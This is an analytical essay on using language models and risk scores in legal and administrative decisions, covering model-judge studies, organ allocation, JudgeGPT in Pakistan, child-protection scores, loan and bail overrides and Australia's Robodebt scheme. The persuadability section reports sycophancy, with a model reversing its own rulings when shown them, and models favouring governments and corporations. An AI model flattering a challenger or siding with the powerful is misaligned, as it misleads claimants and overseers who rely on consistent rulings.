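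These results mean that whoever writes a model's instruction has a lot of power over its decisions. The woman may lose her home if a benefits office tells its model to apply the regulations, but keep it if the office tells the model to be fair. The model would decide thousands of other claims under the same instruction. Yet neither instruction describes the official's job, because a regulation that lets people off for a "good reason" requires some judgment in each case.

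The law relies on many standards of this kind, most often the standard of reasonable behaviour. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about such standards. The models' answers generally followed people's but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also favoured the government and corporations more than people did, which would be a serious fault in a model that decides disputes between claimants and a welfare office.

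Models can be strict even when the law doesn't require it. When one party to a contract faces real hardship, the other may choose to give up a right or share the loss. *AI and the Law*, Ori Katz's summary of his research, reports that people sometimes do this, but GPT-4o almost never shared the loss. Its answers favored strict enforcement on moral as well as legal grounds. Respect for the law can't explain this, because the law allows people to be generous to a debtor.

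### Agreement as a measure of quality

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately.

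The first result is useful to anyone worried about noise, but the conclusion about accuracy doesn't follow from it. Suppose four judges impose sentences of 4, 6, 10 and 12 years, an average of 8, and a model always imposes 9. The model is one year from the average, while the judges are three years from it on average. But if the right sentence is 5 years, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by 3.5 on average. A model close to the average is typical of judges, but it is more accurate than they are only if judges as a group are about right.

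*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also found that models from different families, built by different companies, disagreed with one another about legal questions much less than people did. If models did the sentencing, a defendant's sentence would depend less on which court heard the case, but this agreement also makes Creel and Hellman's worry about shared mistakes more serious.

### When the better advocate wins

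In hard cases, the law supports arguments on both sides. A judge has to be open to persuasion but shouldn't simply side with the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how language models handle this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*.

1. They took 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.
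2. Four models of differing ability acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides.
3. Twenty other set-ups, including some of the same models, acted as judges. Each read the facts and one argument from each side, then named a winner.
4. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random and ran 24,000 trials.

Because of the random assignment, a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would side with each advocate about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from 50%, so a judge that sides with one advocate 75% of the time against another scores 0.25. All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, and the strongest beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

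The researchers also reversed the order of the two sides' arguments and, in another test, gave the models an argument for only one side. The table shows some of the results.

| Model acting as judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Ruling changes when the order is reversed | Ruling changes after hearing only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
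| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without extra reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The first column can mislead. GPT-5 nano seems the hardest to sway there, but more than half of its rulings changed when the arguments swapped places. Random rulings would do about as well. It was probably hard to sway because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. Gemini's low figures in all three columns fit better with a model that reaches a decision and keeps to it.

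Even for the leading models, the order of the arguments affected 11% to 18% of rulings. Ordinary variation explains only part of this, because the same models gave their usual answer about nine times in ten or more when Suttle and Lillis asked them to decide without any arguments. The models that apply a clear rule without mistakes are evidently less consistent when there isn't one.

How a party challenges a ruling can also affect whether a model changes it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom changed its decision when the prompt added only an argument for the other side, but did so 55% of the time when the prompt also included its earlier ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If an office let people argue with such a model after it refused them, many who did would probably get a different answer, whether or not the refusal was wrong.

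Being persuadable is partly a virtue, because a stronger advocate may have found a better legal point. Suttle and Lillis have some evidence of this. They set an advocate against itself and gave one version the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. That version won more often in all eight match-ups, although the differences were small. The results don't show that models are easier to sway than human judges, because nobody knows how judges would do. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, says that finding out would require experiments on judges. He worries that an easily persuaded model would give a further advantage to people who can afford the best advocates.

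A court that wants to rely on such tests also needs the tested model to stay available. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished, so they used its successor for the later trials. A court can keep using a model if it has downloaded the weights, but the large downloadable models were among the most persuadable in this test.

### Two patients and one kidney

A study of organ allocation found a similar rigidity outside the law. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and compared their answers with people's answers in earlier experiments. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

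When one patient was better placed in every respect, models and people almost always agreed. They diverged when each patient was better placed in some respects. People generally preferred younger patients, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of how strongly the other facts favoured the other patient.

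The models' answers also understated how contested these choices are. In 14 such choices, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the answers from each model for which the study reports a figure. When the researchers offered a coin flip as an alternative to choosing, people often took it and the models very rarely did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference.

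Further training improved the models' predictions. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best of them, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 77% of the decisions, up from 58% before the training. This counts against the idea that rigidity is fixed in a model's architecture. But the trained models were poor at predicting when a person would flip a coin. They missed more than three-quarters of those cases, and most of the coin flips they predicted were in cases where the person had made a choice.

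The study shows most clearly that models decide quickly in cases where people see a reason to hesitate. Its dilemmas were simplified and left out the medical matching and legal rules that govern real transplants. People's answers also aren't a moral standard, since a majority could be wrong to hold drinking against a patient.

### Mistakes or equity?

The human judges may have departed from the law by mistake, or they may have been doing equity, which means departing from a rule because it would be unjust in the particular case. A Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom may be "one and the same". Posner and Saran say that whether GPT-4o was the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that scholars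 have argued over for centuries.

Posner leans towards equity because GPT-4o decided like a law student. In his lecture, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experienced judges follow rules less strictly than students do, they may have learned as judges when a rule leads to injustice. Their opinions wouldn't record this, because lawyers expect opinions to give legal reasons, so a model trained on those opinions wouldn't learn it.

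The comparison with students proves less than it seems to, because even if a student applied a precedent more reliably than a judge does, as some might, there would still be many other reasons not to make that student a judge. Most students, for example, have never run a trial or questioned a witness.

The judges' written reasons also count against them, because they discuss a precedent that had no detectable effect on the decisions and omit the defendant's character, which had a large effect. If the judges knew that character had influenced them, the less likeable defendant lost partly for a reason that nobody gave him a chance to answer, and if they didn't know, they can't have considered whether it was a good reason.

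In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) defends this kind of unspoken judgment. He thinks people can sense many of the reasons others act as they do, even when they can't name them, and that AI systems overlook this. An official may well sense that a claimant is hiding something out of shame before being able to say why. But people can't check a factor they can't name, and in the war-crimes experiment the unnamed factor was how sympathetic the defendant looked on paper.

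The accident case only partly supports the equity explanation. Judges who awarded full compensation despite a limit may have thought it unjust to leave an injured person short of money. If the law required a limit in half the versions, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be legally correct half the time by luck, which is close to the 52% that Posner and Saran report. But a concern for justice doesn't explain why judges would apply the old place-of-accident rule in a state that had replaced it, which looks more like habit.

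Researchers could separate the two readings by showing judges both versions of the defendant and asking whether the difference should affect the ruling. Judges who defended the difference with reasons would be doing something like equity. If most judges said it should not affect the ruling, the formalist machine would be closer to what judges themselves think they should do. Even then, somebody would have to deal with the rules that really are unjust in some cases, and a model that has to choose between law and justice isn't well suited to that.

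### Posner's three obstacles

Posner doesn't expect models to replace judges soon, although his experiments found that models followed the law more faithfully than judges did. The University of Chicago Law School lists three obstacles from his lecture. Models can't reliably explain their own reasoning, because the reasons they give may not be what produced the decision. Judges also work within a complicated system of courts that answer to higher courts, deal with other jurisdictions and respond to political and social pressure. Finally, models learn how judges justify decisions in public, which differs from how judges actually reach them, a gap Posner calls the "paradox of the official story".

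The first obstacle applies to human judges too, and the war-crimes experiment is good evidence of this. The institutional obstacle is more practical. A model could decide small claims with human appeal courts above it, but someone would have to decide how it should respond when those courts overruled it, and whether public anger at its rulings should influence later ones. The gap between the official account of judging and actual practice is an obstacle only if that practice is worth learning. If the unrecorded part of judging is mostly habit and prejudice, a model would decide better without learning it.

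Posner also said in his lecture that people should decide the closest cases, those that could go either way, because other people can then dispute the result. The kidney study gives him some support, since the models seldom treated a case as close enough to settle with a coin flip. People could dispute a model's ruling too, but they couldn't ask the model to defend it at a public meeting or vote it out of office, as voters in some American states can do with judges.

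### A lawyer's case for the machine

Zoe McCallum, a media lawyer at the London barristers' chambers Matrix, argued the opposite in a 2026 conference debate. Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) is an edited version of her speech, jokingly credited to Claude "as told to" McCallum. It includes a note that the views aren't necessarily her own.

She first answers the objection that AI makes things up by saying that juries do too, and that models are doing so less often. She then answers the objection that AI is biased with figures on judges in England and Wales. Black judges make up 1.6% of the total, up from 1.4% ten years earlier, women hold 30% of senior court posts, and 70% of court judges used to be barristers. She says a model can learn from any perspective its makers choose to include.

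This reply is less convincing than her figures. A model isn't fair just because human judges lack diversity. Although they were trained on many people's writing, the models that researchers have tested agree with each other more than people do, and they tend to favour governments and companies.

McCallum then claims four advantages for a machine judge. The first is consistency, which the experiments support where the law is clear, but much less where the result can depend on who argues first. She also mentions a study in which parole judges seemed more generous after lunch, but notes in a footnote that other researchers contest it.

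Her second claim is that judging a witness's credibility by watching their face is about as reliable as reading tea leaves, though she admits that machines need to improve at it too. If she is right about faces, human judges could also give them less weight and rely more on documents.

The third is transparency. McCallum hopes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, will show which considerations actually produced a ruling. That would address Posner's first obstacle, but McCallum describes the field as contested, and a court can't yet rely on it.

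Her last advantage is speed. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had a backlog of 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, and some complainants and defendants wait three to five years for a trial. Speed is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on a machine being wiser than a judge. But in many of these cases a jury has to hear witnesses, and writing rulings faster wouldn't shorten their testimony.

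### What the written cases leave out

In these experiments, the models received preselected facts. Suttle and Lillis's models, for example, read three paragraphs that another model had condensed from the real judges' opinions. In an ordinary court or welfare office, much of the work is finding out what happened. If the office's records suggest that the woman opened her appointment letter but she says she didn't, someone has to decide whether she did before considering the question of shame.

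Paar (2026) argues that judging requires social skills to find facts, legal skill to assess them, and the ability to justify the result. A judge can ask the woman where she kept her post, and learn from her answer that she never saw an eviction notice either. A model given a finished summary can't ask about something the summary leaves out. A model that interviewed her might, but this experiment didn't test that.

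The person's own words and manner can also matter. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors in controversial criminal cases. The models tended to keep their early impressions, and their votes partly followed ideology or affinity with the defendant. A defendant's emotional statements could help or hurt their case. This differs from GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy, probably in part because the researchers gave the models jurors' profiles to act out. A court that chose a model for its detachment would therefore have to test it in the exact role it would play. The study adds that body language and facial expressions might make a defendant's remorse more moving than text can.

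None of the rulings in the experiments had real consequences. The 61 judges in the accident case knew that their decisions would not leave an injured person without compensation and that no appeal court would review them. They had 50 minutes, while a judge in a real case could take longer and ask the lawyers for more argument. Real courts may therefore get such cases right more than 52% of the time.

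Real litigants would also adapt to a machine judge. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* suggests that lawyers could use its simulated jurors to rehearse a trial and revise their strategy. If a court used a model that anyone could buy, a landlord's lawyer could test 500 versions of an argument on it and file the one that won most often, while a tenant without a lawyer would probably file her first draft.

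## What changes when a machine helps an official, and when it replaces one?

An office that buys a risk score or a language model can let it decide, or give it to an official who decides. In experiments, people usually decide better with a machine than without one, but the machine's answers alone would often have been better still. These results only partly support the common expectation that an official using a machine will decide best because the two should catch each other's mistakes.

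### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well the two did it together. In nearly all the combinations, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final choice.

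Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

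Two tasks from one research project show how both results can be true. The AI was equally accurate on each task, and the researchers recruited participants for both from the same pool.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

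A pair's score is the AI's score, plus the mistakes the person corrects, minus the right answers the person spoils. With the hotel reviews, people spoiled four more answers in every hundred than they corrected. They still scored far higher than the 55% they managed alone, presumably because they often accepted the AI's answer. With the birds, they corrected 17 more answers in every hundred than they spoiled.

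Across the studies that Vaccaro and her co-authors collected, when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, by an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, but this explanation is a guess. The second result is a problem for anyone who wants officials to supervise risk scores, because formulas have usually predicted people's behaviour at least as well as experts have.

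The type of task mattered too. Pairs showed a loss in performance when they had to choose from a fixed set of options, as a bail judge does, and may have shown a gain when they had to write or design something. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had chosen its answer, made no reliable difference.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is demanding because an office can't know which is better until it has tested both on its own cases, and many never do. The experiments also scored only what the researchers chose to measure. If a claimant is owed a person's attention, a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting.

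Much of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

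Still, more capable AI has apparently not removed the loss. The loss may persist because when an AI system makes fewer mistakes, a person has fewer to correct and more right answers they could wrongly reject. Pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Their gains over people working alone were also larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations, contrary to the earlier result. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, which also differed in other ways.

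### Pakistan's judges

Pakistan has more than two million pending cases and fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its judiciary worked with three researchers to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the program searches about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the question, and writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open and check.

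In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT? | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

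The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. Judges practised research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check the program's citations against the original sources. The course greatly increased their use of the program. Judges who took it logged in about 56 times on average and typed about 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had the program but took only the generic course. Before the trial, only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with any language model, so many may not have known what to ask one.

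The official records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the program and the targeted training in March 2024. In the median district, this share was about 20%. By the end of the year, that share was associated with about 1,848 more resolved cases than a share of zero, an increase of 6.3% on the average district's 29,200.

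That is a surprisingly large effect. If only the newly trained judges worked faster, each must have resolved roughly 30% more cases, although they logged in to the program only once or twice a week. They may have used it for the slowest parts of their work, or their colleagues may have benefited indirectly. But the districts may also have differed in other ways, since judges volunteered for the trial and some districts had more volunteers. The researchers found that the districts were similar beforehand, and the result held when they left out each region in turn, but so far they have only one year of court records from after the rollout. The evidence that the program helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

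Faster work didn't lead to more appeals. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, which could easily be chance. This is reassuring, but a litigant may accept a bad ruling because an appeal costs too much. It will also take years to learn how often higher courts reverse these decisions.

Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the training. It chose the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But a GPT model may be biased towards writing that another GPT model helped produce, and the judges submitted the opinions themselves.

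In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask the program to explain a law, a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the outcome and wanted help with writing or editing. In another fifth, the judge asked for more, such as an assessment of the right decision or an order whose reasons the judge had barely outlined. A judge who merely signed such an order would be issuing a machine-made decision. The logs don't show how often that happened, because they end when the judge leaves the chat.

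Targeted training also changed these habits. Judges who took the course used the program more to summarize and to improve their own text. They asked it fewer open-ended legal questions. Language models are especially likely to answer such questions with invented law, and the answers are hard to check.

No group of cases went to JudgeGPT alone, so the trial can't show whether the judges improved on what the program would have decided without them.

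### A risk score for child protection

Child protection offices in the United States receive about four million calls a year reporting suspected abuse or neglect, more than they can investigate. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which families to visit. They investigate about 30% of the cases they discuss. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether a risk score helped these teams choose.

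The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. It summarised the family's history with the authorities, which the workers could also look up, but left out the new allegation, which they read for themselves. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see the score for only a randomly chosen set of families. Grimon and Mills then used hospital records from the whole state to follow what happened to the 4,681 children.

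Children whose score the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children. If showing the score made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. An index combining injuries with other signs of possible maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which narrowly meets the standard. The clearest difference was in the share of children in the top 1% for harm, which was 60% lower, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

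The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring families more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. When they could see the score, the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm, and investigators found injuries on more of the children they did visit. In their notes, the teams also mentioned siblings and custody more often and paid more attention to whether something new had happened. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's past and left them more time for the current report. If so, this was a useful division of labour, with software summing up the history and people judging the allegation.

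The effects on disparities are less certain. Without the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, came to more harm than other children. With it, these gaps were 50 to 80% smaller, but the reductions could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant reduction because of a software error, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

Among children with below-average scores, teams that couldn't see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a non-Black child. When teams could see the score, that gap almost disappeared. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

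### Would the score have done better alone?

The county could not legally have let the score decide whom to investigate. It has to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and it shouldn't investigate a family with a long history over something that isn't abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a rule under which the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores.

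Where the rule and the teams would have made the same choice, hospital records showed the result. Where they differed, the researchers made assumptions that favoured the rule. For example, they assumed that children the teams had investigated would have come to no extra harm if the rule had passed them over. Even so, the rule did no better than teams who could see the score. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to them any further. Grimon and Mills conclude that teams using the score would outperform the rule alone, but the difference in harm was within the margin of error, so it is safer to say that the rule showed no advantage.

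Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, are more favourable to the score and less impressed by its effect on workers. Vaithianathan led development of the Colorado tool, and the two studied a very similar one in a large western county. Because of a technical fault, screening teams there could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

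Teams with access to the score were somewhat less likely to investigate low-scoring families, and when they did investigate one, they were more likely to use the less intrusive of two procedures. The score didn't lead them to investigate more high-scoring families. The effects faded over time, even though workers consulted the score more often. Workers may have come to ignore the score, or they may have learned to predict it.

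This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. After the county introduced the tool, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, though the average score was the same. These raw figures show the opposite of the main finding, which depends on statistical adjustments for differences between the meetings. The researchers also couldn't compare morning and afternoon meetings from before the tool was introduced, because the time stamps were unreliable.

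Haim and Vaithianathan found that a policy based on the score alone would have been better than the workers at identifying children whom the authorities later removed from their homes. But the developers had trained the score to predict removal, which is a decision by the authorities and not a direct measure of harm. Hospital records are a fairer test because the developers didn't have them. A child can also be at high risk without gaining much from another visit. In the Colorado trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated by the county within the previous year.

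Haim and Vaithianathan suggest a compromise in which teams would investigate every high-scoring family unless they gave reasons for an override. The Colorado data suggest that this would add little, because teams that could see the score already investigated most of the children the rule is meant to catch. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above average when they could.

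### Disagreeing about loans

Lending decisions are easier to evaluate than child protection decisions, because a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repays. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The pairs made better decisions than either the people or the algorithm alone.

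ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, a 2026 interview with Lu, describes the loan officers as encouraged to question the algorithm. But the researchers varied how much information the officers had and whether they could see the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Seeing those factors barely changed how often officers disagreed with the algorithm, but made their overrides more likely to be right.

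The most useful warning sign was a recommendation that didn't fit its own explanation. The algorithm might recommend refusing a loan while listing mostly favourable facts about the borrower. Officers who overrode such recommendations tended to improve the result. But the algorithm was already very accurate, so there were few mistakes to correct, and disagreeing with it too often made the results worse. According to Lu, the pairs of officer and algorithm rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who went on to default. A bank that looked only at its losses from bad loans would miss much of that benefit.

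People can also contribute information that the algorithm doesn't have. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more to profits, beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved, when they gathered and used "soft information", which is hard to put into a form, and less when they were tired or disliked algorithms. A lender's profit is only a rough guide to whether it treats borrowers well, but the result fits the Colorado trial, where the workers knew about the new allegation, which the score did not reflect. The people judging hotel reviews had no extra information of this kind.

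An office that wants its staff to improve on a machine's decisions therefore has to give them information the machine lacks, such as answers from an interview or a fact missing from the database. It also has to check whether staff catch the machine's actual errors, because average results don't show this.

### Robodebt

Utah's acne pilot is too new to show much about what happens when software replaces people. Australia used software this way nationwide from July 2015 to November 2019, in a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits that became known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

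People on benefits told the government what they earned each fortnight, while the tax office had employers' figures for the year. The Department of Human Services had long compared the two, but a mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. Each year, staff picked out about 20,000 files where an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't clear things up, required the employer to supply more specific payment details.

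Robodebt replaced most of this with software. According to extracts from the commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia, an automated system compared the figures and required the person to go online and explain any mismatch. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over fortnights, often using the period of employment the employer had listed.

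Suppose a student called Mia earns $1,500 a fortnight from a casual job for 13 fortnights. Then her shifts stop, so she claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. Her employer lists the job as lasting all year and reports that she earned $19,500, which averages $750 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

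| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on the benefit | $0 | $750 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $300 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $3,900 |
| Benefit paid | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Debt | $0 | $3,900 |

Mia owes nothing, but the system bills her for $3,900. The employer's total is correct, so if the website asks whether she agrees with it, a truthful "yes" results in the debt. To disprove the debt, she has to find payslips that show when she earned the money. She may have to do this years later, and the employer may no longer exist. Under the old procedure, a compliance officer could have asked the employer for the dates.

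Her case would not have been unusual. Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the royal commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that the method in effect assumed that many people had stable earnings all year. He thought stable earnings were especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission said the scheme had made many people feel like criminals and traumatised them on the off-chance that they owed money.

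### An unlawful rule, applied automatically

Much of what went wrong didn't depend on a computer. An official who applied the averaging rule by hand would have sent Mia the same bill. She would have received no bill if the software had used her real fortnightly earnings. The system did its arithmetic correctly, so Robodebt provides little evidence about whether a well-designed machine can judge claims accurately.

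Before the scheme began, officials also had warnings that the rule was unlawful. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But in January 2015 Human Services told the minister in a briefing that the law might need to change, and Social Services raised the same concern with Human Services.

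Automation added scale. At 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have reviewed fewer than 90,000 while Robodebt ran. Each review also gave an officer a chance to notice that someone like Mia had earned all her money before she claimed. The software repeated the same mistake in every such case, and each person it billed had to discover and prove the mistake individually.

A human signature on every debt would not necessarily have prevented the harm. An officer who had to follow the averaging rule, and had no time to ring an employer, would have approved Mia's bill. People with the power to stop the scheme also knew that something was wrong. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped raising debts based on averaging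 alone.

In its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. It also said that people should have a clear way to get a decision reviewed and a plain explanation of how the system works, and that agencies should make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Raymond Sun, a technology lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, took the report's main message to be that there should have been "a human in the loop", but the commission's recommendations on automation are less simple than that.

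None of those recommendations requires a person to make every decision. Other recommendations are for more face-to-face help for vulnerable people and better ways for front-line staff to report problems to managers. An expert who had seen the averaging rule in 2015 could have worked out Mia's false debt on paper before the system sent its first letter.

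## Can the person who signs off correct the machine and answer for the result?

People who want a human to approve every decision a machine proposes usually expect that person to catch the machine's errors and to answer for the result. A reviewer might do one without the other, since someone who misses most errors can still be the person everyone blames for them.

### When overrides help

Suppose software proposes a yes-or-no decision on each of 1,000 benefit claims and gets 900 of them right. A reviewer overrides 15% of the proposals at random. Of those 150 overrides, about 135 turn a right decision into a wrong one, and about 15 correct an error. The office ends up with 900 − 135 + 15 = 780 right decisions, 120 fewer than if nobody had reviewed the claims.

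Real reviewers don't pick at random, so what matters is how well they choose. If a reviewer makes k overrides and a share h of them fall on errors, the number of right decisions changes by:

kh − k(1 − h) = k(2h − 1)

In yes-or-no cases, then, overrides help only if more than half of them correct errors. Meehl's broken-leg exceptions had to pass the same test. It is hard to pass when errors are rare. In the example, a reviewer who makes 150 overrides has to catch at least 76 of the 100 errors. If better software makes only 50 errors, a reviewer who still makes 150 overrides will do more harm than good even if they catch all 50.

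The standard changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose wrongly refusing a claim does four times as much harm as wrongly paying one. A reviewer who checks only refusals then reduces total harm if more than one in five overrides is correct. When there are more than two possible answers, as with the length of a prison sentence, an override can replace one error with another.

### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

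Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well judges choose which algorithmic recommendations to override. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or jail. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to jail, and 18% overall.

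A judge who overrides the algorithm may only be more lenient than its designers, not mistaken about anyone's risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Like the New York bail researchers, they used other judges' releases to estimate how the people she had jailed would have behaved if released.

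On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges had similar politics and experience, though far fewer of the successful ones had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues think the successful judges did better because of how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The successful judges were also more likely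 to release people on condition that they got treatment or counselling, and less likely to demand money.

The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been free before trial and was now accused of a serious violent crime, they released fewer defendants who had no connection to that crime. A graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points. The better judges did not react this way.

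The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for the court to reliably identify the best ones and let only them override the algorithm. The court could more easily teach all its judges which facts are worth considering, as the researchers suggest. The result also depends on bail having one lawful aim, preventing misconduct. A sentencing judge who overrides a risk score may be weighing blame or mercy, and a count of later arrests wouldn't show whether she was right to do so.

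### Trusting the machine too much, and too little

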